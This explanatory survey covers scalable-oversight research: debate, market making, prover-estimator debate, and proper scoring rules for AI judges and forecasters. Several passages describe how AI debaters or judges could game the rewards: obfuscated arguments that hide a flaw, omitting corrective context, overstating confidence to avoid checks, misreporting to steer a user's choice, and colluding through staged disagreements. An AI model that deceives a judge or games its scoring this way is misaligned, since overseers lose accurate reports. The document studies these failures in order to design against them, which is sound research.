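Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models. Each model played both the predictor, which gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the arguer, which wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange stopped after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 points of each other. The questions covered facts, common sense and ethics.

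The final answer was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen models gained most, averaging between 6 and 10 percentage points on each dataset. GPT and Llama models gained less, and their average accuracy fell slightly on questions about justice. Changes for individual combinations ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1.

These gains provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because the experiment involved no training and no judge. The last prediction served as the final answer, so the experiment did not test whether a model can predict someone else's settled belief. The baseline was the model's own first answer, and some of the improvement may come from having more chances to think. The stopping rule was also loose, since it would count predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% as stable even though the favoured answer had changed. Gho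 and colleagues add that they assumed good faith from both roles and did not test deceptive arguers.

### Paying for improvement instead of change

A reward for changing someone's mind can discourage corrections. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a striking claim that would raise this estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. A buyer scored by the log rule would value the claim alone at 0.45 bits and the claim with its context at only 0.06 bits, so the seller leaves out the context. The paper's own figures, 2 bits and 1 bit, apply if the event happens.

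Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution for markets is recursive inspection, in which a language model examines information on the buyer's behalf before deciding whether to pay for it. To decide, the model can look for further information about the first piece, such as a fact-check, and inspect that in the same way, down to a fixed depth. The buyer keeps everything bought along the way. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer can't expect to do better under any other protocol that bases decisions on purchased information in the same way.

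They propose training AI models with a related reward that generalises market making. Copies of a model add information in turn until adding more would not raise any copy's expected reward. The judge then uses all the information to work out how much each piece improved the decision. In the example, the final credence is 20%. Measured against that credence, the misleading claim lowered the expected log score by 0.07 bits when it moved the judge from 10% to 40%, so it earns a negative reward. The correction raised the score by 0.13 bits when it moved the judge from 40% to 20%. Hubinger's arguer would have earned 0.30 for the claim and 0.20 for the correction.

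At equilibrium in their model, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably overturn, and the later copies add nothing. This equilibrium can suppress true information. Suppose a true statement would improve the decision by 1 unit, a misleading reply to it costs almost nothing, and the evidence that exposes the reply costs 100 units. No copy would provide that evidence, so the first copy doesn't make the true statement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for the market version but have not tested either mechanism experimentally.

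### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a similar weakness when a false argument is much easier to construct than to refute. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could always tell which of Alice's half-counts was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a very large number is prime. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that it isn't, but finding its factors could take any computer too long. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he has to pick a range to challenge, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Alice can split that range again, and after three such rounds his chance is one in a thousand.

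This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered in debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters built long arguments containing an error that their opponents couldn't locate. An honest debater may also need a long argument, and in both cases the judge sees much the same exchange, in which one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere and the other says there isn't.

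*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability, and Alice chooses which subclaim to examine next. To gain from her choice, she must say whether Bob's probability for that subclaim is too high or too low.

In the factoring example, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice says 90% is too low for her chosen range, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. If she says it is too high, the average is also zero. Bob must also state how the subclaims are related, in this case that exactly one is false. If the ten subclaims were independent, they would all be true 35% of the time, which would contradict his belief that the number isn't prime.

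### How the rewards expose a wrong probability

The debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's probability for it. The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0. In each one, Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). Except in the last round, she also offers subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, and a random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. Let v be 1 if the marks support the current claim and 0 if they don't. Alice's reward is

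s × (v − p) / ρᵏ,

and Bob's is the negative of this. In the last round, v is the judge's verdict on the remaining claim. The number ρ describes how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in its parts. Alice also receives a small opening reward, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

This reward is linear in p, and a judge rewarded by a linear score did best by claiming certainty. Bob has no such incentive, because Alice chooses the direction after seeing his number. If a claim is 70% likely to be true and Bob says 90%, Alice says "too high" and gains 0.2 on average. If he says 50%, she says "too low" and gains the same. She gains nothing on average only if he says 70%. Bob is like a market maker who posts a price and lets someone else choose whether to buy or sell.

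Suppose now that Alice is honest and Bob assigns her true claim a probability of only 20%. If he rates the subclaims accurately, they will support a probability far above 20%, and Alice profits from the inconsistency immediately. If he underrates them to stay consistent, Alice picks the one he underrated most, and he faces the same choice in the next round. Eventually he must correct himself or contradict the judge.

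Bob could still get away with a large error about a claim if his errors about its parts were tiny. An argument is ρ-stable if misjudging each part with a probability of at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρε. In such an argument, Bob's error can shrink by a factor of at most ρ in each round. The reward per unit of error grows by the same factor, which offsets the shrinkage.

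Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. One in four of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with ten steps that must all hold, a 1% risk at each step can add up to a 10% risk overall, so ρ is 10.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob. And for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff across questions to

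P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as the developer likes, at the cost of more computation for Bob. This second part needs no stability, so false answers don't pay even when Alice obfuscates. A true answer may not pay either, if the only arguments for it are unstable.

A second theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can. It guarantees that Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions if each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that she is right more than 95% of the time, but only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

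Bob may also need a lot of computation. The bound includes a factor of 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. Stability helps most when there are many subclaims, because the developer needs on the order of ρᵈ debates for a useful training signal instead of qᵈ (64 instead of 1,000 with ρ = 4, q = 10 and d = 3), but the bound on Bob's computation is also weakest in these cases. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training would find him.

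The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error by using the probability of each subclaim separately.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but leave open how often there is. In the replies, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes argued that the difficulty had always been to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and that a protocol can avoid being fooled by rewarding neither. Irving agreed that this needed experiments. Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee depends on Bob knowing what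 Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of one model and Bob can read Alice's reasoning.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play both roles on questions about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the judge. They trained the estimator directly on the Brier score, using the stand-in judge's labels for the subclaims, rather than on the game's own reward. This should have made the estimator's task easier.

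Its calibration still didn't improve reliably. Rolling accuracy for the smallest model stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model every estimate was close to 50%. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger prover often produced subclaims barely related to the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they don't think it refutes the theory. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to break down an argument or assess its parts. The debates were also short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so whether the protocol achieves its main purpose remains untested.

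### Who is scored against what

| | Debate with a scored judge | Market making | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the probability | The judge | The predictor | The estimator |
| What it refers to | Which answer is correct | The judge's final belief | Each claim in the argument |
| What it is scored against | Ground truth | The judge's final probability | The estimator's own later probabilities, then the judge's verdict |
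| How the other side earns | By raising the judge's probability for its answer | By changing the prediction | By saying which way the estimator is wrong |
| What training is meant to produce | Debaters with correct answers | A predictor to deploy | A prover with correct answers |

Neither of the newer protocols needs ground truth for training, which makes them attractive for questions that nobody can yet answer. But a predictor that is perfectly calibrated about the judge can still be badly calibrated about the world. If judges settle on 90% for claims that are true only 70% of the time, the ideal predictor outputs 90%. A developer would have to correct that figure using questions with known answers, or score it against later events.

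In prover-estimator debate, the judge's errors affect the outcome only through the last claim, but a prover that can predict those errors could steer the debate towards claims the judge gets wrong. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable Bob can keep Alice from gaining much, on average, by correcting his estimates. Bob's opening probability for the answer may therefore be inaccurate on any particular question, which matters if a developer wants to show it to users.

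## Scoring verdicts when the answer comes later

Experimenters can usually score a judge as soon as the debate ends, because they already know the correct answer. If the question is about the future, they have to wait for its resolution, when the answer becomes known.

### From the debate to the score

Suppose two AI debaters argue in March about whether a new bridge will open by the end of the year, and the judge moves from 50% to 80% for "yes". The developer records the transcript and every probability with its date, so that nobody can revise a forecast afterwards. The answer is known as soon as the bridge opens, perhaps in June, or on 31 December if it hasn't opened. The judge's log score is then −0.32 bits if the bridge opened and −2.32 bits if it didn't.

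The developer can reward the debaters on the day of the debate, based on the judge's belief. Under the linear payoff, the debater who argued for "yes" receives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 in March, whatever happens to the bridge. As before, a false argument that persuaded the judge equally would earn the same reward. The developer can't reward accuracy until the bridge's outcome is known.

Delaying payment weakens the judge's incentive but needn't distort it. If the payment date is the same for both answers, a judge who values a later payment at 80% of an immediate one multiplies every score by 0.8, which doesn't change the best report. In the bridge example, the dates differ if the developer pays as soon as the answer is known, in June for a "yes" outcome and in December for a "no". A judge with a credence of 60% who discounts only the December payment, again at 80%, does best by reporting 0.6 / (0.6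 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 65%. The developer can avoid this by always paying on 31 December.

A model judge does not get impatient waiting for its score, but the developer may replace the model before the answer arrives. The score can then only help train its successor.

### Paying debaters for a better forecast

A developer who is willing to wait for the correct answer can also use it to reward the debaters. This rewards them for choosing well if they chose their own answers. But if the developer assigned the sides, the reward depends on the luck of the assignment and not on anything the debaters say.

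Market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced for prediction markets, pay people for improving a shared forecast. In a debate, the shared forecast is the judge's probability. A debater who changes it receives the log score of the new probability minus the log score of the old one, once the answer is known. Moving the judge from 50% to 80% earns log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits if the bridge opens and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits if it doesn't. A debater with a credence of q in "yes" therefore expects

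0.68q − 1.32(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above 66%.

A debater expects to earn the most when the judge ends up with the debater's own credence, for the same reason that a judge does best by reporting honestly. For example, a debater who is 80% sure that the bridge will open expects to earn 0.28 bits by moving the judge from 50% to 80%, but only 0.08 bits by moving the judge from 50% to 95%. If a photograph of the finished roadway would make the judge overconfident, the debater has a reason to add that the safety inspection is still to come. Under the linear payoff, the same debater would keep quiet about the inspection.

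This also changes the debaters' incentives. If they are copies of one model and both put the chance of "yes" at 80%, both have an incentive to bring the judge to 80%, and the one assigned to argue for "no" may earn most by conceding. The developer then loses an advocate for the weaker side. Debaters are still rewarded for correcting mistakes. If the first debater pushes the judge to 95%, the second can expect 0.20 bits for bringing the judge back to 80%, the same amount the first gave up by overshooting.

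### Splitting the credit

When debaters alternate, each receives the change in score that followed its own turn.

| Turn | Judge's probability for "yes" | Payment if the bridge opens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 50% to 80% | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| Debater B | 80% to 60% | −0.42 | +1.00 |
| Debater A | 60% to 75% | +0.32 | −0.68 |
| Total | 50% to 75% | +0.58 | −1.00 |

The intermediate probabilities cancel, so the total score depends only on the judge's first and last probabilities. If the judge starts at 50%, two debaters can never score more than 1 bit between them, however long they debate. The arguer in Hubinger's market making could score more by pushing a prediction back and forth, but here the gains and losses from doing so sum to zero.

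Each debater's share of the total still depends on who speaks first. Suppose each debater has an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. The first to speak moves the judge from 50% to 80%, and the second moves the judge from 80% to 94%. If the bridge opens, they earn 0.68 and 0.23 bits, so both would rather go first. If they have the same piece of evidence, as two copies of one model might, the first speaker earns the whole total.

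Other evidence is useful only in combination, so debaters prefer to wait before revealing it. In the earlier question about whether an odd number of switches is on, suppose there are two switches and each debater can see one. The first debater to reveal a switch leaves the judge at 50% and earns nothing, while the second settles the question and earns a full bit. In a short debate, both might wait until no turns are left. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that even ordinary prediction markets guarantee honest reports only for the first kind of evidence, where the participants' signals are independent given the outcome. With a model judge, the developer could replay the arguments in both orders and give each debater its average score, which would be half a bit here.

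Colluding debaters can't raise their joint payment by staging a disagreement, as long as the developer charges them for losses as well as paying them for gains. If the developer forgives losses, one debater can mislead the judge into lowering the probability from 50% to 20%, and the other can correct this by raising it to 80%. The second debater then earns 2 bits if the bridge opens, whereas a single honest argument that moved the judge from 50% to 80% would have earned 0.68 bits. Colluding debaters can also profit from a staged disagreement if the developer starts counting only after the opening statements, so the starting probability should be the one the judge gave before anyone spoke.

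### How many outcomes it takes

A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probabilistic forecast was accurate. Suppose a judge has said 70% many times, and the developer wants to know whether those events happen 70% of the time or 60%. With n independent questions, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, n must be 84, or 96 if the calculation uses 60% instead of 70%, so roughly 100 questions are enough.

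Comparing two judges by their scores takes more questions. Suppose one judge always reports 70%, another always reports 60%, and the true probability is 70%. The first judge's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the advantage reaches two standard errors only after about 340 questions. The second judge scores better whenever fewer than 65% of the events happen. The developer is in effect trying to tell 70% from 65%, and halving that gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

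Rewards to debaters are just as noisy. A debater who correctly moves the judge from 50% to 60% receives 0.03 bits on average, and it would take about 390 debates to show that this was more than luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar warning about forecasting tournaments. In the paper's example, a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

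All of these figures assume independent questions, but a hundred questions about one election may have only a handful of independent outcomes. Errors in the recorded outcomes also distort the scores. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, a judge with a credence of 99% gets the best expected score by reporting 94%.

### Old questions and quick ones

Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already been resolved, but a model's training data may include the answers. If the debaters can recall the outcome, the debate is an ordinary one between debaters who know the answer. A judge trained on such debates may learn that confident debaters are usually right, and then trust them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A search tool can also leak the answer by returning articles written after the event.

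One precaution against a model remembering the answers is to use only questions that resolved after its training data ends. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, left a margin of at least 30 days and switched off web search. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayed past events for training and testing forecasters, withholds the outcomes and market prices from the model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and compares models' scores by when each event occurred relative to the model's training cutoff. A sudden improvement on events before the cutoff would suggest that the model remembered the outcomes.

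Less time has passed since a newer model's cutoff, so the questions available to score it tend to be those that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that few questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, have resolved, and that most of those had the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has an interest in finding fault, but the point is sound, because good calibration about next week's commodity prices is weak evidence of good calibration about the next decade.

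Early answers can also be a biased sample of the full set. Suppose a developer asks in January about 100 bridges that might open by the end of the year. Sixty will open, 20 of them before July. In July the developer has 20 answers, all of them "yes", and a judge trained on those would learn to report 100%. The developer should wait until the deadline has passed before scoring any of the batch.

*FutureSim*, another 2026 system that replays world events, gives more weight to earlier forecasts while still rewarding forecasters who update on new evidence. A forecast made the night before an event is usually easier and less useful than an earlier one.

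### Forecasts from models that exchange arguments

In the closest experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models worked together and exchanged arguments, with no assigned sides and no separate judge. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups mixed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others consisted of three copies of one model. The members of a group received either the same background notes or different ones.

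Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 Polymarket questions. They compared the combination of three independent forecasts with the result of two rounds of mutual criticism.

| Forecasters | Brier score, independent | Brier score, after exchanging arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Different models, different notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 0.153 | 0.145 |
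| Copies of one model, same notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Copies of one model, different notes (Schneider and Schramm) | 0.169 | 0.170 |
| Copies of one model (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) | 0.159 | 0.170 |

Exchanging arguments helped mixed groups slightly and either did nothing for copies or made them slightly worse. Only the result in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for four comparisons. The exchange had no consistent effect on calibration. The background notes made little difference, so the experiment can't show whether models gain by pooling what they know.

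The last row fits the same pattern. The calibration error was 0.020 with and without criticism, but discrimination, the other part of the Brier score, fell from 0.110 to 0.100 with criticism. Criticism may have led the copies to drop useful disagreements. But the difference in total score could easily be due to chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a gap of this size, after correcting for their ten comparisons, would take roughly 2,000 questions or more. None of their five ways of combining models beat the market's score of 0.152, although the models could look up the market's recent prices.

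Any form of debate has to beat simple averaging of forecasts, which is cheap and works well. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, the Brier score fell sharply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, and fell a little further by 15. Mutual criticism cost Nechepurenko and Shuvalov $0.23 per question, which would have bought about seven independent forecasts at their price of $0.10 for three.

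The most favourable result comes from football. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies forecast 44 results of the 2026 World Cup before play. Groups of three chatted in messages of about seven words until they agreed on a team and a probability. Averaging four groups' answers gave a better Brier score than averaging 12 independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. The groups did about as well as Polymarket, even though the models knew only the teams' names and had training data at least ten months old. But one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did better alone than the groups did. The researchers point out that nobody could have picked it in advance, since it was the weakest of the three on two of their other tasks. The apparent tie with the market is also uncertain, because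 it rests on only 44 events.

Two smaller findings add little. Copies of DeepSeek v3.2 did slightly better in *FutureSim* when they ran together, but they already had that advantage before seeing each other's forecasts. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) re-ran four online human forecasting debates under rules meant to keep forecasts consistent with arguments. Accuracy improved in three of them.

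None of this tests whether opposed debaters would help a less informed judge. Debate may work less well for forecasting than it did for the short stories. In the story debates, one side was defending the true answer and could quote the story to support it. In forecasting, neither debater knows what will happen and both may have true evidence, so the judge has to weigh the evidence rather than catch a lie.

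### Checking a random sample

Some answers remain unknown unless someone investigates. An expert might need a month to establish whether a software repair is correct. In such cases, the developer can check a random sample of verdicts. Suppose the developer checks each verdict with 10% probability, regardless of what the judge reported, and unchecked verdicts score zero. Each possible report then has one-tenth of the expected score it would have if the developer checked every verdict. The same report still has the highest expected score, so the scoring rule remains strictly proper.

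The incentive to report honestly gets weaker. A judge with a credence of 70% who reports 90% now loses 0.022 bits on average instead of 0.22. Multiplying the scores by ten restores the average loss to 0.22 bits, but makes the judge's total much more variable.

Checking only doubtful verdicts gives judges a reason to overstate their confidence. Suppose the developer checks only verdicts below 90%. Log scores are never positive and an unchecked verdict scores zero, so a judge with a credence of 70% expects −0.88 bits for reporting 70% and zero for reporting 90%. Every judge who is less than certain would then report at least 90%. Checking only verdicts of 90% or more would instead push every report below 90%.

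Changing the score for unchecked verdicts doesn't solve this. If unchecked verdicts score −0.5 bits, judges who are less than 89% sure still have an incentive to avoid a check, and those who are surer now have an incentive to attract one. If the developer uses a positive score, such as one minus the Brier score, and gives unchecked verdicts zero, all judges have an incentive to attract checks.

The developer can instead give every verdict some chance of being checked and divide the score of each checked verdict by that chance. For example, the developer could check half of the verdicts below 90% and 5% of the rest, doubling the first group's scores and multiplying the second group's by 20. On average, each verdict then gets the same score as it would under full checking. But a wrong verdict of 95% would occasionally lose 86 bits. The smaller the chance of a check, the more debates the developer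 needs before these rare, large penalties average out.

The developer may also choose what to check by topic before the debate begins, so that the verdict cannot affect the choice. But a judge who knows that some topics are never checked has no reason to be careful about them.

### Verdicts that change the outcome

How people act on a verdict can determine whether anyone learns the answer. A user who reads that a repair is probably faulty won't install it and may never learn whether it would have worked. Sometimes the action changes the answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

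| Predicted risk | Extra care | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.65 |
| 71% | yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.13 |
| 20% | no | 90% | 0.58 |

The forecaster gets the best score by predicting exactly 70%, which denies these patients the care that would save most of them. The prediction is also wrong, since 90% of them then die. Hudson cites 2023 work by Oesterheld and colleagues that found both problems are general. Proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to make outcomes more predictable, and the prediction with the best score usually differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it.

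The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, and then choose. But only the prediction for the chosen option is tested, which can reward a judge for lying. Suppose a judge assesses two rival repairs and knows that the first has a 50% chance of working and the second 25%. The user will install whichever looks better. If the judge is honest, the user installs the first, and the judge's expected log score is −1 bit. If the judge claims that the first has only a 20% chance but is honest about the second, the user installs the second, and the judge's expected score rises to −0.81 bits, because a probable failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the user always picks the best-looking option. Chen and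 colleagues showed a year later that it can be prevented if the user sometimes picks at random and every option has some chance of being picked. This is much like a random check, but few users would agree to install a repair that they expect to fail.

Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters and pays each its own score minus the average of the others'. If the user installs the more predictable repair, everyone's score improves equally, so nobody gains. With two judges, the user takes the more favourable prediction for each repair and installs the repair that then looks best. Suppose one judge claims that the first repair has a 20% chance of working and the other honestly says 50%. The user installs the first repair, and the honest judge finishes 0.32 bits ahead on average. If one judge instead exaggerates the second repair's chances to 60%, the user installs that repair, and a rival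 who said 25% gains 0.36 bits on average. Hudson proves that the user always picks the best option at equilibrium, and that no other symmetric kind of payment achieves this.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two judges who read the same debate at least have the same evidence, but they may interpret it differently. In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions. Those trained competitively became more accurate and more useful, while the others became less accurate once they had learned to influence which action was chosen. Competitive training also stopped this behavior in networks that had already learned it. Nobody has yet tried competitive training with debates.

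A simpler precaution is to choose some questions at random, keep the verdicts on them secret, and score only those verdicts, because a verdict that nobody reads can't affect what happens. The drawback is that the people who asked those questions get no help.

### Stand-ins for a late answer

When the truth won't be known for decades, or ever, a developer can score the judge against someone else's probability, such as that of a later judge who has read a longer debate. The first judge's best report is then the average of the probabilities the later judge might give, as in market making. If the later judge sees everything the first saw and more, and both reason consistently from the same prior, that average equals the first judge's own credence, so the first judge does best by reporting its credence honestly.

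Honest reporting no longer gives the first judge the best expected score if the second judge, whose verdict stands in for the answer, doesn't see the first judge's evidence. Suppose both judges start at 50%, and each sees one independent piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The first judge's evidence favours "yes", so its credence is 80%. The second judge has a 68% chance of also seeing evidence for "yes" and will report either 80% or 20%. Its expected report is 61%, so the first judge does best by reporting 61%, which understates the evidence that only the first judge has seen.

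Reciprocal scoring, proposed by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2021, is similar. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. This encourages forecasters to think about what a careful person would conclude, but gives them little reason to include evidence that the other group has probably missed. Srinivasan and colleagues list it among several such schemes that have had mixed results in experiments.

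Showing the report to the stand-in creates the opposite temptation, to exaggerate. In the same example, suppose the second judge takes the first judge's report at face value and adds its own evidence. Compared with a report of 50%, an honest 80% improves the first judge's score by 0.28 bits. A report of 95% improves it by 0.65 bits, because the exaggeration also pushes the second judge's report higher.

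Srinivasan and colleagues designed the self-resolving prediction market to avoid both problems. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and add their own. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 10%. All but the last few forecasters are then paid for how much they improved on the previous report, as in a market scoring rule, but with the last report in place of the truth. The last few receive a flat fee. Enough independent evidence comes in after each scored report that exaggerating has little effect on the final number. If all the forecasters repeat the same probability, nobody improves on the previous report, so the scored forecasters earn nothing.

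Under these rules, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof requires forecasters who reason perfectly, share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth. A developer could build such a market from a series of judges, each reading a fresh debate on the same question, but their evidence would probably not be independent in this way, because debates between copies of the same models are likely to share blind spots. A later judge might then repeat an earlier judge's mistake with more confidence.

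Field evidence is scarce. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders by the final prices, which turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. This accuracy doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid by the actual results. If they had known that the final prices would determine their pay, they would have had a reason to guess where the price was heading.

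Agreement between forecasters can be reassuring without being good evidence that they are right. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* checks one AI system's forecast for 2040, a 7% probability, against another system's 8.8% and a human expert's 5% to 10%. If all three relied on the same news and conventional wisdom, they could easily all be wrong.

A developer could split the reward, giving part of it now, scored against the stand-in, and the rest at resolution. The judge's best report is then a weighted average of its own belief and the answer it expects from the stand-in. If 80% of the reward depends on the stand-in, a judge who believes 70% and expects the stand-in to say 90% should report 86%, so the delayed part of the reward corrects only a fifth of the error.

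The outcomes that do arrive may be more useful for recalibrating the stand-in before the developer scores anyone against it. Recalibration requires years of records on questions of the same kind, which may not exist for a forecast about 2040.
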